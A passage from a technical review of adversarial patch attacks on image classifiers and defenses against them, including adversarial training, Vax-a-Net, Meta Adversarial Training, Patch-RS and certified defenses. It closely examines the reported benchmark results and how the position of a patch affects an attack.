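| DOA, exhaustive search | 62.0 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 50.6 |
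| GDPA | 62.2 | 58.3 | 56.9 | 53.2 |

At face value, these results are strong. A patch covering 5% of the image reduces the normal classifier's accuracy to 0.1%, while the GDPA-trained classifier loses only nine percentage points. The networks also rank in the same order at every patch size.

Only the comparison between the two DOA classifiers isolates the effect of position. They fill their rectangles in the same way but differ in how thoroughly they search for a position, and the one trained with exhaustive search scores 3.3 points higher at 5%. The validation set has 50,000 images, so the choice of test images can't explain that gap, though differences between training runs might. The 2.6-point gap between GDPA training and the better DOA classifier combines the effects of position, pixels and length of training. The table has no ImageNet classifier trained at random positions, so it doesn't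 show how much position search as a whole contributes.

The ImageNet figures are for an attacker who doesn't search for the weakest position. Li and Ji describe LaVAN as training its pattern at a random position on a random image at each step, and Kang and colleagues also class it as an attack that picks positions at random. Li and Ji had two attacks that do search for the weakest position, but their cross-tests with those attacks cover only faces. They also don't give the number of LaVAN steps or restarts for the ImageNet test. The test patches covered 5% of the image or less, at most about half the area of the 70×70 training patches.

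In a much harder test, Zhong and Liu's patch-trained classifier for 100 ImageNet classes kept 39.6% accuracy under their strongest attacks, with patches of only 14×14 pixels. Li and Ji's classifier kept 58.3% against a larger patch, 23×23 pixels or 1% of the image, on a task with ten times as many classes. The networks differ, but a stronger attack seems likely to lower the 53.2% considerably.

The normal classifier's 41.4% accuracy under 1% patches is also odd. In the comparison of attacks, LaVAN patches of that size fooled an undefended ImageNet classifier 89.2% of the time, which should leave at most 11% accuracy. At 41.4%, the attack flipped only 46% of the images that the classifier normally gets right.

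With 2% patches, LaVAN is stronger in the defense test, where it flips about 99% of the correct images, than in the other test, where its success rate is 92.8%. A weaker version of LaVAN in the defense test therefore doesn't fit the other columns. The two tests must differ in some way that matters most for the smallest patches, possibly in the network. Li and Ji name VGG19, with 72.4% accuracy, as their ImageNet target, and the defense test's 76.6% can't come from the same model on the same images. Whatever the cause, the 1% column is the least trustworthy, and the drop from 41.4% to 0.7% between 1% and 2% shouldn't be read as a threshold in how patches work.

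### The 14 points of clean accuracy

All the adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers get about 62% of clean images right, a large drop from the normal classifier's 76.6%. The GDPA-trained classifier makes fewer mistakes overall than the normal one only if more than about 21% of images carry a 5% patch and the rest are clean. Few systems are attacked that often, although an operator may reasonably care more about a mistake that an attacker planned than about a random one.

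The 14-point drop may not come from patch training. Li and Ji trained the robust classifiers on 10,000 images, ten for each class. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so a hundred passes over the small set would show the classifier fewer images than one pass over the full data. They also used a learning rate ten times as high as for the faces and signs, which is a large step for a classifier that has already finished training. Both choices would make a classifier lose some of what it had learned, even without patches.

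The clean accuracies also suggest that the attack did not cause the loss on ImageNet. The four robust classifiers trained against very different attacks, yet their clean accuracies are within half a percentage point of each other. On the traffic signs, the same four kinds of training gave clean accuracies from 92.9% to 98.5%. If the attack were responsible for the loss, the ImageNet accuracies should have varied more too. The missing control, fine-tuning the normal classifier on the same 10,000 images without patches, would take little compute. If its clean accuracy also fell to about 62%, patch training would not have caused the loss.

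The size of the loss is uncertain as well. If the starting point was VGG19 at 72.4%, the loss is about ten points.

### Is patch training feasible at this scale?

In their survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022) argue that conventional adversarial training is unachievable for patches, because a patch can go in too many places and computing new patches at every iteration is infeasible. They add that patched images differ so much from ordinary ones that training on them shifts the classifier's decisions and lowers its accuracy on unpatched images.

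The first objection is correct about trying every position with a full PGD run, but nobody trains that way. With the gradient-based search, DOA takes about 134 passes per image, so fine-tuning for five epochs on all of ImageNet takes some 860 million passes. An ordinary 90-epoch training run takes about 230 million, so the fine-tuning would use as much compute as roughly four ordinary runs. That is a lot, but well within the means of a large laboratory. The exhaustive search with 70×70 rectangles would come to about 30 ordinary runs if each test image counted as a full pass. The generator reduces the compute per image much further. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), which presents a data set of ready-made patches for testing classifiers, calls GDPA a good candidate for adversarial training because it runs so quickly.

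The evidence for the second objection, that training lowers clean accuracy, is mixed. Rao and colleagues saw no loss on CIFAR10, and the survey credits them with improving robustness. GDPA training lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points on traffic signs and not at all on faces, while DOA lowered it by several points on signs. Only the ImageNet results, which come from a small training set, show a large loss for every method.

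Two teams, Kang and colleagues and Fu and colleagues, make the related complaint that adversarial training against patches protects only against the attacks used in training. Neither team's main comparison includes an adversarially trained classifier, so their experiments don't test the claim. The results on face masks and eyeglasses in *FACESEC* and *RADAP* give it some support. Li and Ji's ImageNet classifiers are a limited counterexample, since training on GDPA patches also protected against LaVAN patches, though both are squares.

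### ImageNet classifiers since 2021

Researchers who defend ImageNet classifiers have mostly stopped retraining them. Kang and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both leave the classifier unchanged and use a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise, to find the patch and paint over it. On ConvNeXt, Fu and colleagues' defense lowered clean accuracy from 83.9% to 82.3% and kept 82.2% under LaVAN. When the attacker took the cleaning step into account, accuracy under LaVAN was 88.3% on images that an undefended Inception-V3 classifies correctly. These defenses are appealing compared with a classifier that loses 14 points of accuracy before any attack. However, they require a slow diffusion run for each image, and Fu and colleagues' version assumes that a square can enclose the patch.

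Work on vision transformers, which split an image into tiles and process them as a sequence, has gone in a similar direction. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) applies random transformations to tiles it flags as suspicious, and *Filtered-ViT* (2025) describes a transformer built to withstand several patches at once. Neither trains on patches at optimized positions. Kimhi and colleagues criticize most defenses for assuming a fixed placement, and studies that optimize position and content together for doing so on only a few examples.

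The closest related method at full ImageNet size searches for positions, as ROA's first stage does with a grey rectangle, but has no second stage to optimize pixels. It builds on PatchCleanser, a defense that covers parts of the image with large masks at test time, so that some of the masks are sure to hide the patch. To prepare the classifier for masked images, PatchCleanser's original training put two 128×128 masks at random places on each 224×224 image. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) instead finds the single mask that raises the loss most, then the worst second mask to add to it, and fine-tunes the classifier on the result. With 36 candidate masks, this search tests about 70 masked versions of each image, while testing every pair would take more than 600.

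## Training against patches that work on any image: Vax-a-Net and Meta Adversarial Training

GDPA's generator takes an image as input, so a classifier trained against it learns to resist patches made for one image at a time. An attacker who prints a sticker has to use the same patch in every scene. Two teams have trained classifiers against such universal patches, but neither ran a real search for the patch's position. Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2020), in *Vax-a-Net*, and Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training*, both placed patches at random in training and testing. Metzen et al. came closer to a search by drawing five random combinations of patch and position for each training image and keeping the one with the highest loss.

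### Vax-a-Net: a generator that starts from noise

Vax-a-Net's generator is a five-layer network that turns a list of random numbers $z$ and a target class $c$ into a 64×64 patch. The program cuts the patch to a circle, rotates it by up to 45 degrees, scales it to between 1% and 25% of the image and pastes it anywhere. Write $A$ for this pasting step, as in Brown and colleagues' formula for universal patches. The generator $G$ minimizes the cross-entropy loss for the attacker's class,

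$$\mathbb{E}\big[L\big(f(A(G(z,c),x,l,t)),\,c\big)\big],$$

which rewards patches that make the classifier answer $c$. The classifier minimizes a sum of three losses,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L\big(f(A(G(z,c),x,l,t)),\,y\big)+L\big(f(x),\,y\big)+2\,L\big(f(x_c),\,c\big)\big],$$

where $x_c$ is a clean image of class $c$. The first loss is for patched images and the second for ordinary ones. The third blocks an easy way to cheat: a classifier could resist every "toaster" patch by never answering "toaster", even for toasters.

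Gittings and colleagues started with classifiers already trained on ImageNet. They first trained the generator alone until its patches succeeded about 80% of the time, then updated the generator and the classifier in turn, batch by batch. The generator makes a patch in under a second, while earlier attacks took several minutes to compute one. The whole procedure took two to three hours on one graphics card.

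They tested three networks with Brown and colleagues' attack, run for 1,000 iterations with five restarts and computed against the network under test. Each test image got a patch for one of ten target classes. All figures are percentages. Attack success is the share of images that the classifier assigns to the attacker's class, and accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly:

| Network | Patch size | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, Vax-a-Net | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, Vax-a-Net |
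|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | no patch | – | – | 69.2 | 72.5 |
| | 10% | 91.0 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 41.0 |
| | 25% | 99.0 | 38.5 | 0.6 | 14.7 |
| Inception-v3 | no patch | – | – | 77.0 | 77.2 |
| | 10% | 88.0 | 4.7 | 6.8 | 51.3 |
| | 25% | 97.9 | 33.2 | 1.4 | 23.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | no patch | – | – | 78.8 | 80.3 |
| | 10% | 88.4 | 0.4 | 9.3 | 60.7 |
| | 25% | 94.9 | 18.0 | 2.3 | 35.0 |

The defense looks better when measured by attack success than by accuracy. With a 10% patch, the defended VGG-19 gives the attacker's label for 5.3% of the images and the right label for 41.0%, so it misclassifies 59% of them, mostly with labels the attacker did not choose. An attacker who only wants a mistake could probably cause more errors, since these patches are designed to produce a particular label.

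Some of the lost accuracy comes from the patch hiding part of the image. Gittings and colleagues also attacked the defended networks with patches computed on the undefended ones. On VGG-19, accuracy under those patches was 64.2% when they covered 10% of the image, about eight points below the clean figure. Patches computed against the defended network itself lowered accuracy by another 23 points. At 25% of the image, accuracy was 49.5% under the old patches and 14.7% under the new ones. The training made the old patches much less harmful, but an attacker who has the new weights can still compute damaging ones.

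Clean accuracy did not fall on any of the three networks. It rose 3 points on VGG-19, but Li and Ji put an undefended VGG19 at 72.4%, so the gain may only make up for a difference in how the two teams prepared their images. By contrast, Li and Ji's DOA and GDPA classifiers had a clean accuracy of only 62%. Gittings and colleagues trained on all 1.2 million images instead of 10,000 and used a tiny learning rate, which is consistent with the suspicion that the small data set caused Li and Ji's loss.

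The training and test patches targeted the same ten classes, so the table doesn't show how the classifiers handle patches for the other 990. Training raised VGG-19's accuracy on clean images of the ten classes from 61.6% to 90.8%, presumably because the third loss gave those classes extra weight.

### The printed patch

Gittings and colleagues also printed a patch that makes a VGG network output "potpie", placed it on or next to objects from 47 classes, and took 126 photographs with a phone. They report that attack success fell from 90.3% for the undefended classifier to 6.6% for the defended one.

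Those rates count only the photographs to which the classifier gave either the label "potpie" or the correct label. The undefended network answered "potpie" for 84 photographs and the correct label for 9, while the defended one answered "potpie" for 5 and the correct label for 71. Out of all 126 photographs, the patch's success rate still fell sharply, from 67% before the defense to 4% after it. But the defended classifier was right on only 56% of them, and it gave 50 a label that was neither "potpie" nor correct.

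The experiment used a single patch, and Gittings and colleagues don't say whether they computed it against the defended or the undefended network. If they used the undefended network, the test was easy, because in the digital tests on VGG-19, 10% patches computed that way made the defended network output the attacker's label only 1.2% of the time.

### Why a universal patch goes stale

A developer who trains against universal patches faces a different maximization from the image-specific one. If $m_l$ and $\delta_l$ are the mask and the content moved to a random position $l$, the loss to be reduced is

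$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y,l}\Big[L\big(f((1-m_l)\odot x+m_l\odot\delta_l;\,w),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The maximum is now outside the average, because one patch has to work across all images and positions. Finding that patch takes a long run over many images. The attack that Metzen and colleagues use for testing takes 2,500 steps with 64 images each, or 160,000 forward and 160,000 backward passes. The best patch also depends on the weights $w$, so a developer would have to repeat the whole run after each weight update.

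Training on a set of universal patches computed beforehand is a shortcut that teaches the classifier to resist those patches but leaves it vulnerable to others. Lee and colleagues found this problem in the object detector YOLOv5, using patches made by their Incremental Patch Generation method, though they report no results for classifiers. After they trained the detector on 50 ready-made patches, the success rate of those patches fell from 62.1% to 16.2%. When they ran the same attack again on the trained detector, its new patches succeeded 58.8% of the time, so nearly all of the protection was against the patches in the training set.

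Even the 16.2% may be too low. With the patches on, the trained detector had an average precision of 75.5, far above its 46.8 on clean validation images. Perhaps Lee and colleagues measured the 75.5 on images the detector had trained on.

### Keeping a thousand patches current

Metzen and colleagues use the fact that one training step changes the weights only slightly, so yesterday's patch is a good place to start looking for today's. Meta Adversarial Training (MAT) stores a set of patches, which they call meta-patches, and updates them alongside the classifier. For each training image, it goes through these steps:

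1. Draw a stored patch and a random position five times, and keep the draw with the highest loss.
2. Improve the patch with five signed gradient steps on this image, without moving it.
3. Paste the improved patch into the image and use the result to update the classifier's weights.
4. Move the stored patch a quarter of the way toward the improved one.

Suppose a pixel in the stored patch has the value 0.40, the step size is 0.04, and all five steps increase the pixel's value. The patch applied to the training image then has the value 0.60 at that pixel, while the stored value moves only a quarter of the way there, to $0.75\cdot 0.40+0.25\cdot 0.60=0.45$. This small update keeps a single image from overwriting the changes made using the other images. The update rule comes from Reptile, a meta-learning method that learns a good starting point for many related tasks. Here the tasks are attacks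 on slightly different versions of the classifier, and a good starting point makes five steps enough.

A patch improved on one image is no longer strictly universal. Metzen and colleagues accept this because five steps adapt the patch to that image only slightly, and reusing one image and position makes the gradients less noisy.

Meta Adversarial Training also has to keep the stored patches from all becoming the same. For a data set with 200 classes, it stores 1,000 patches and gives each a fixed target class in rotation, so each class is the target of five patches. Each patch starts as a shrunken photograph of its target class and has its own step size, drawn at random between 0.0001 and 0.1. Giving patches targets and starting them from photographs each made the trained networks more robust.

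In an experiment on traffic light detection, training with more patches and more steps made the detector more robust. Its mean average precision was 41 on clean images. Under an attack restricted to smooth, low-frequency patterns, it was 35 after training with ten random-start patches and three steps, 27 with ten patches and one step, and 17 with one patch and one step. The undefended detector scored 16, so training with one patch and one step gave almost no protection.

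Each training image needs six forward and backward passes, including the one that updates the weights, and five more forward passes for the draws. Training took about two days on one graphics card. That is an hour longer than ordinary adversarial training with the same number of steps, and about four times as long as training without attacks.

### Results on Tiny ImageNet

The classification experiments used Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64×64 images, and 24×24 patches that cover 14% of the image. The patches could be up to 26 pixels from the center, including in the middle of the image, where Rao and colleagues allowed none. Metzen and colleagues trained a ResNet from scratch five times for each method, so one lucky run can't explain the differences.

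Meta Adversarial Training (MAT) was tested against a 2,500-step attack with seven step sizes and three momentum settings. The attack started from random noise, started from photographs, or used a low-frequency filter. No setting brought MAT's accuracy below 50%. Ordinary adversarial training, which computes a new patch for each image in five steps, did not improve robustness to universal patches under the best-tuned attack. It looked fairly robust under most of the attack settings, so a developer who tried only a few could easily have concluded that it worked.

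Metzen and colleagues also ran Patch-RS, the patch version of the black-box attack from *Sparse-RS*, to check that MAT wasn't just hiding its gradients. The accuracies in percent were:

| Training | Patches used in training | Accuracy under Patch-RS |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 4.8 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | A new patch per image, five steps | 22.9 |
| Shared adversarial training | A new patch per batch of 128 images, five steps | 25.5 |
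| Universal adversarial training | One patch, updated once per batch | 26.7 |
| MAT | 1,000 stored patches, five steps | 56.9 |

The standard network's accuracy on clean images is 55%, slightly below the MAT-trained network's accuracy under attack. MAT therefore can't have lowered clean accuracy much, if at all. When Metzen and colleagues trained the same architecture against faint universal changes to the whole image, clean accuracy dropped to 48%.

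*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still presents MAT as the way to adapt adversarial training to universal patches. However, the experiment used only small images, and MAT's lead over the other methods disappeared once the patches reached about 40×40 pixels, or 39% of the image.

### Random positions against universal patches

Ordinary adversarial training and MAT both paste their patches at random positions and both use five steps. MAT's stored patches make the difference between a network that fails and one that keeps more than half of its accuracy. MAT's five draws per image also try five positions, which is a crude position search, but a version with a single random draw still clearly beat ordinary adversarial training at about the same compute. Adding draws made the network more robust, though ten gave no further gain. Each draw changes both the patch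 and the position, so it's impossible to tell how much of that improvement is due to position.

On Tiny ImageNet, training on patches with well-optimized content, without searching for positions, seems to be enough to defend against universal patches at random positions. Vax-a-Net supports a weaker version of this claim, because its classifiers rarely gave the attacker's label for patches covering 10% of the image but still made many mistakes. Neither team compared its method with training that also searches for patch positions, so a search might have helped.

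An attacker who searches for a position that works can succeed much more often. In Kimhi and colleagues' maps, a ready-made universal patch covering 5% of the image fooled a standard ResNet-50 on 39% of images at random positions, but 84% of images had at least one position where it worked. Nobody has made such maps for Vax-a-Net or MAT, which could have a similar gap despite good results at random positions.

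Image-specific patches with a position search are even harder to defend against, and Vax-a-Net was never tested against them. Whether MAT was depends on how Metzen and colleagues ran Patch-RS, which can compute a patch and a position for each image or one patch for all images. They don't say which they did, but a universal patch seems more likely, because a patch tailored to each image and covering 14% of it should have pushed accuracy well below its level on clean images.

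Rao and colleagues' check with a universal patch doesn't settle the question, because they ran it on a network trained on image-specific patches.

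## What an attacker gains by choosing the position

Training on patches at random positions leaves a weakness only if an attacker gains much by choosing the position. Rao and colleagues' tests give one estimate of this gain for networks trained on patches. When the attack could move the patch in four directions instead of leaving it in place, AT-Rand's error on CIFAR10 rose by 2.4 points and AT-FullLO's by 5.5. On the traffic signs, the increases were 5.1 and 3.2 points. These gains are small partly because the attack without movement already tried about 31 random positions per image and counted the most damaging one. Moves of 2 pixels may also miss weak spots that a search over the whole image would find. Two other experiments used wider searches, but on networks that had never trained on patches.

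### Random search over the whole image

The random search attack in *Sparse-RS* needs no gradients. It makes a random change to the patch, runs the network on the patched image and keeps the change if the loss falls. The loss is the score of the true label minus the highest score of any other label, so a negative loss means the network's answer is wrong.

Random search suits the choice of a patch's position because it only has to propose positions where the patch fits. Every proposal is a whole-pixel position, and the search can jump across the image as easily as it can move by one pixel. Each trial takes one forward pass, which counts as one query for an attacker who sees only the network's scores.

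The version for patches, Patch-RS, starts with a patch made of 1,000 overlapping squares in random colors and repeats two kinds of trial:

1. Four times in a row, recolor a random square inside the patch, and keep each change that lowers the loss.
2. Once, shift the whole patch by a random distance in each direction, and keep the new position if it lowers the loss.

The longest permitted shift shrinks during the attack. On a 224×224 image with a budget of $N$ queries, it is

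$$h^{(i)}=168\,\Big(1-\frac{i}{N}\Big)$$

pixels at query $i$. With 10,000 queries, it is 168 pixels at the start, 84 halfway through and 17 after 9,000 queries. A shift that would push the patch over the edge stops at the edge. If a 20×20 patch starts in column 60 and the attack draws a shift of 150 to the right, for instance, the patch lands in column 204, the last one where it fits. The recolored squares shrink too, so the attack explores at first and refines later.

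Croce, the first author of *Sparse-RS*, and his colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with 20×20 patches, which cover 0.8% of the image. The targets were ordinary VGG-16 and ResNet-50 networks, and the black-box attacks had 10,000 queries per image:

| Attack | VGG success (%) | VGG mean queries | VGG median queries | ResNet success (%) | ResNet mean queries | ResNet median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
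| Rao and colleagues' attack, estimated gradients | 55.1 | 5,879 | 7,230 | 40.6 | 6,870 | 10,000 |
| PatchAttack (reinforcement learning) | 46.1 | 6,085 | 8,080 | 49.0 | 5,722 | 5,280 |
| Random position search with SignHunter | 82.6 | 2,479 | 514 | 75.3 | 3,290 | 549 |
| Random position search with Square Attack | 85.6 | 2,367 | 533 | 78.5 | 2,877 | 458 |
| Patch-RS | 87.8 | 2,160 | 429 | 79.5 | 2,808 | 438 |
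| Rao and colleagues' attack, exact gradients | 98.3 | – | – | 82.2 | – | – |

The three attacks in the middle share the same position search and differ only in how they change the pixels. SignHunter and Square Attack are existing methods for making faint changes to the whole image. All three beat both black-box baselines by at least 26 points, but the position search does not explain the whole gap. The adapted version of Rao and colleagues' attack uses ten of every eleven queries to estimate the gradient and one to test a move. Its 10,000 queries therefore allow about 900 pixel updates and 900 moves of 5 pixels, while Patch-RS tries 8,000 pixel changes and 2,000 moves.

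Patch-RS fools the classifier on half of the images within about 430 queries. Fewer than 90 of these queries test a new position, and the patch can still shift by 160 pixels at that point, so the attack succeeds on these images before its position search has narrowed to small shifts.

An attacker with exact gradients should do much better than one who sees only scores. In the last row, the gap is more than ten points on VGG but under three on ResNet. The ResNet gap may be small because short moves left some patches stuck in poor positions, where better pixel updates help little, but nobody has tested this explanation.

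One ablation varies how the attack divides its trials between position and pixels. The results for Patch-RS, averaged over five random seeds, were:

| Share of trials spent on position | VGG success (%) | VGG median queries | ResNet success (%) | ResNet median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.5 | 542 | 78.4 | 533 |
| 20% (standard) | 87.8 | 429 | 79.5 | 438 |
| 50% | 86.8 | 352 | 79.6 | 316 |
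| 80% | 82.4 | 485 | 75.3 | 443 |
| 90% | 76.8 | 779 | 72.0 | 731 |

Raising the share of trials spent on position from 10% to 50% hardly changes the success rate, but it cuts the median number of queries by 35% on VGG and 41% on ResNet. The extra position trials make the attack succeed sooner on easy images without making it succeed on many more images. Above 50%, too few trials are left for the pixels and the attack weakens. The ablation has no run at 0%, where the patch would stay at its starting position, so it doesn't show how much the position search adds in total.

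### The same patch at every position

PatchMap, a benchmark of vulnerability maps by Kimhi and colleagues, separates the effect of position from that of content by moving a patch around the image without changing its pixels. It centers the patch on every second pixel in each direction, a grid of 112 × 112 = 12,544 points, and records the network's prediction and confidence at each one. A 50×50 patch lies wholly inside the image at 88 × 88 = 7,744 of these points.

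Kimhi and colleagues also tested three ways to choose a position without querying the classifier: a random position, the best of four preset positions around the center ("fixed"), and a position chosen with a segmentation network. The table compares both sets of results, giving the percentage of correctly classified images on which a patch fooled a standard ResNet-50. Each patch is named after the label it was made to produce.

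| Patch | Size | Fixed | Random | Segmentation-guided | Best position on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 50×50 | 32 | 39 | 46 | 84 |
| Plate | 25×25 | 15 | 19 | 21 | 79 |
| Electric guitar | 50×50 | 27 | 32 | 36 | 94 |
| Electric guitar | 25×25 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 82 |

Placing the same patch at the best position instead of a random one adds 45 to 63 points. The gain is larger for smaller patches, which makes sense because a small patch has to land on an important part of the image, while a large one covers more of the image wherever it is placed.

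The large "plate" patch fools 84% of images at some position and 39% at a random one. For an image it can fool, it therefore works at about 39/84 = 46% of positions on average, compared with 24% for the small patch. If every such image had these shares, five random tries would find a working position 95% of the time for the large patch and 75% for the small one. The real shares must vary widely between images, so the true figures are lower, but an attacker who can test a few placements probably gets much of the gain from choosing the position. In training, a single random position on an image the patch can fool would work nearly half the time with the large patch, but only about a quarter of the time with the small one.

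The last column is somewhat doubtful because the maps can cover only a fraction of the possible placements. The result for the smallest patches is also surprisingly high, with a 10×10 patch supposedly fooling 69% to 71% of images at its best position. Patch-RS reached 79.5% on a ResNet-50 with four times the area, a similar number of trials and pixels adapted to each image. Still, even with 20 points subtracted, the figures in the last column would remain far above those for random placement.

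Segmentation-guided placement is a cheap way to get some of this gain. The attacker slides a window the size of the patch over the output of a segmentation network, DeepLab-v3+, and picks the place where the total object confidence is highest:

$$(k^*,\ell^*)=\arg\max_{k,\ell}\sum_{(a,b)\in W_{k,\ell}}\big(1-p_{\text{background}}(a,b)\big),$$

where $W_{k,\ell}$ is the window centered at $(k,\ell)$. This requires no access to the classifier under attack.

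Kimhi and colleagues report an average improvement of eight points over random placement, but across the 25 combinations of network, patch and size in their detailed results, the gain averages four points and never exceeds seven. In the table above, the heuristic closes between 3% and 16% of the gap between random placement and the best position. One reason it gains so little may be that DeepLab-v3+ was trained on a data set with 20 classes, so it has no label for most of what ImageNet contains. Another is that much of an object's area isn't especially sensitive, as the paper's example maps show.

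Segmentation-guided placement was also more effective against an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The large "plate" patch fooled 39% of images with segmentation-guided placement, 36% at random positions and 31% at fixed ones. Over all six combinations of patch and size, segmentation-guided placement raised the fooling rate by an average of 3.7 percentage points over random placement, the same as on the ordinary ResNet-50.

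This network was not trained on patches, however. Kimhi and colleagues used the method from *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), which trains on faint one-step changes to the whole image. This training roughly halved the success of small patches at random positions, for instance from 19% to 9% for the 25×25 guitar, but these were ready-made patches, not optimized against this network. The result therefore does not show whether training on patches at random positions leaves a gap.

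### Positions that hide the patch

Some attackers also want the patch to go unnoticed, which changes what counts as a good position. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, short for "invisible adversarial patch", choose the position from two maps of the image. The first, $J_y$, comes from Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to highlight the regions that support the label $y$. The second, Sens, estimates how easily a person would notice a change at each pixel. The position is

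$$(i',j')=\arg\max_{i,j}\sum_{k,l}\frac{J_y(i+k,\,j+l)}{\mathrm{Sens}(i+k,\,j+l)},\qquad \mathrm{Sens}=\frac{1}{\sigma+\lambda},$$

where the sum runs over the patch's window, $\sigma$ measures how much neighboring pixels differ and $\lambda$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Busy texture has a large $\sigma$ and hides changes well.

Suppose a 2×2 patch could go on a dog's smooth nose or on its shaggy neck (the numbers are invented). On the nose, $J_y$ is 0.9 at all four pixels and $\sigma$ is 0.05, so the sum is about $4\cdot 0.9\cdot 0.05=0.18$. On the neck, $J_y$ is 0.5 but $\sigma$ is 0.20, which gives 0.40, so the attack picks the neck. An attacker who didn't care whether the patch was visible would compare only the $J_y$ values and pick the nose.

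Once the attack has chosen a position, it keeps that position fixed, as in ROA. It then changes the image's own pixels without altering their base color. With patches covering 14% of the image, it made four ImageNet networks classify 99.1% to 99.6% of the images as "toaster". In a study, 28 participants correctly picked out the altered image 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for an attack that limits each pixel's change but ignores human vision.

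These results don't show how much the position rule contributes. LaVAN, which has no position search, reached 93.6% to 100% on the same four networks, so patches this large leave little room for improvement. The ablations Dutta and Zhang describe vary the patch size, the penalty for visible changes, the update rule and the number of steps, but don't replace the chosen position with a random one.

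A developer could still use the rule for training, without the visibility term. Grad-CAM takes one forward and one backward pass, and a graphics card can compute the sums for all windows in a single operation. But for a ResNet-50 at this image size, the Grad-CAM map has only 7×7 cells, so the rule would suit large patches better than small ones.

The attack does expose a weakness in defenses that look for the patch and paint over it. After the diffusion-based defenses of Kang and colleagues and of Fu and colleagues had processed the images, the network still classified 99.8% and 98.6% of them as "toaster", compared with 53.2% and 39.8% for LaVAN patches. Faintness seems to matter more than position, because the other faint attack also reached 95.7% and 92.1%. A classifier trained on patches doesn't have to find them. Its training attack can produce faint patches, so in principle its robustness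 covers them too, up to the patch size used in training.

### Stronger searches against patch-trained classifiers

Attacking DOA, AT-FullLO and the GDPA-trained classifiers with a strong search over both position and content would measure the gap directly. Nobody seems to have published such a test, although one could easily appear in a comparison table in a paper about another defense. The existing results each cover part of the question.

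Wei and colleagues' position-only attacks on GDPA-trained face networks succeeded up to 15.4% of the time on FaceNet and 18.8% on ArcFace, so some weak positions remained. Their search kept the sticker off the eyes, nose and mouth because a real face recognition system may check for a living person. An attacker who can cover those features and adapt the sticker's pixels should succeed more often.

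Li and Ji let the attacker choose both the patch's position and its content, but only with ROA and GDPA, on ten faces. Zhong and Liu's Sparse-PGD caused far more errors than Rao and colleagues' attack on the same patch-trained networks. AT-FullLO's 45.1% error was measured with Rao and colleagues' attack, using many restarts, so the true error could be much higher.

Patch-RS would make a good first test. With 10,000 queries on each of 1,000 CIFAR10 images, it would take 10 million forward passes, less than a third of the 36 million forward and backward passes in Rao and colleagues' heaviest attack. It could also place patches in the center of the image, which they excluded. Because it uses no gradients, it would reveal whether a network seems robust only because training made its gradients uninformative. *Sparse-RS* used random search to test two MNIST classifiers against scattered pixel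 changes, and raised their errors from the 31% and 28% found by the best earlier attacks to 55% and 51%. Those earlier attacks also used no gradients, because the classifiers' gradients take too much computation.

Attacking each patch-trained classifier twice, once with the patch's position fixed and once with the attack free to change it, would measure how much an attacker gains from position search. Including both AT-Rand and AT-FullLO in the test would also show whether training with position search reduces that gain.

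### A guarantee for every position

Wu and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether anyone could certify robustness against rectangular occlusion attacks, and whether certified methods would work as well in practice as DOA. Certified defenses now exist for ImageNet. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) defines them as defenses that compute, for each test image, the worst result that any patch of a stated size could cause, whatever its position and content. Jacob and colleagues name PatchCleanser, which hides the patch behind large masks, as the state of the art for single-label classifiers. On ImageNet it has 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the image. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training* (2023) fine-tuned a vision transformer on the worst mask positions instead of random ones, which raised certified accuracy against 3%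 patches from 58.1% to 62.3%. This 4.2-point gain came from position search in training, with no patch content involved. Li and Ji's GDPA-trained classifier scored 56.9% under 2% LaVAN patches, but unlike the certified figures, that one could fall under a stronger attack with the same patch size. The networks differ, and the newer ones probably account for much of the certified defenses' lead. Certification also requires more computation, because the defense must classify many masked copies of every image, and the guarantee doesn't extend beyond the stated patch size.
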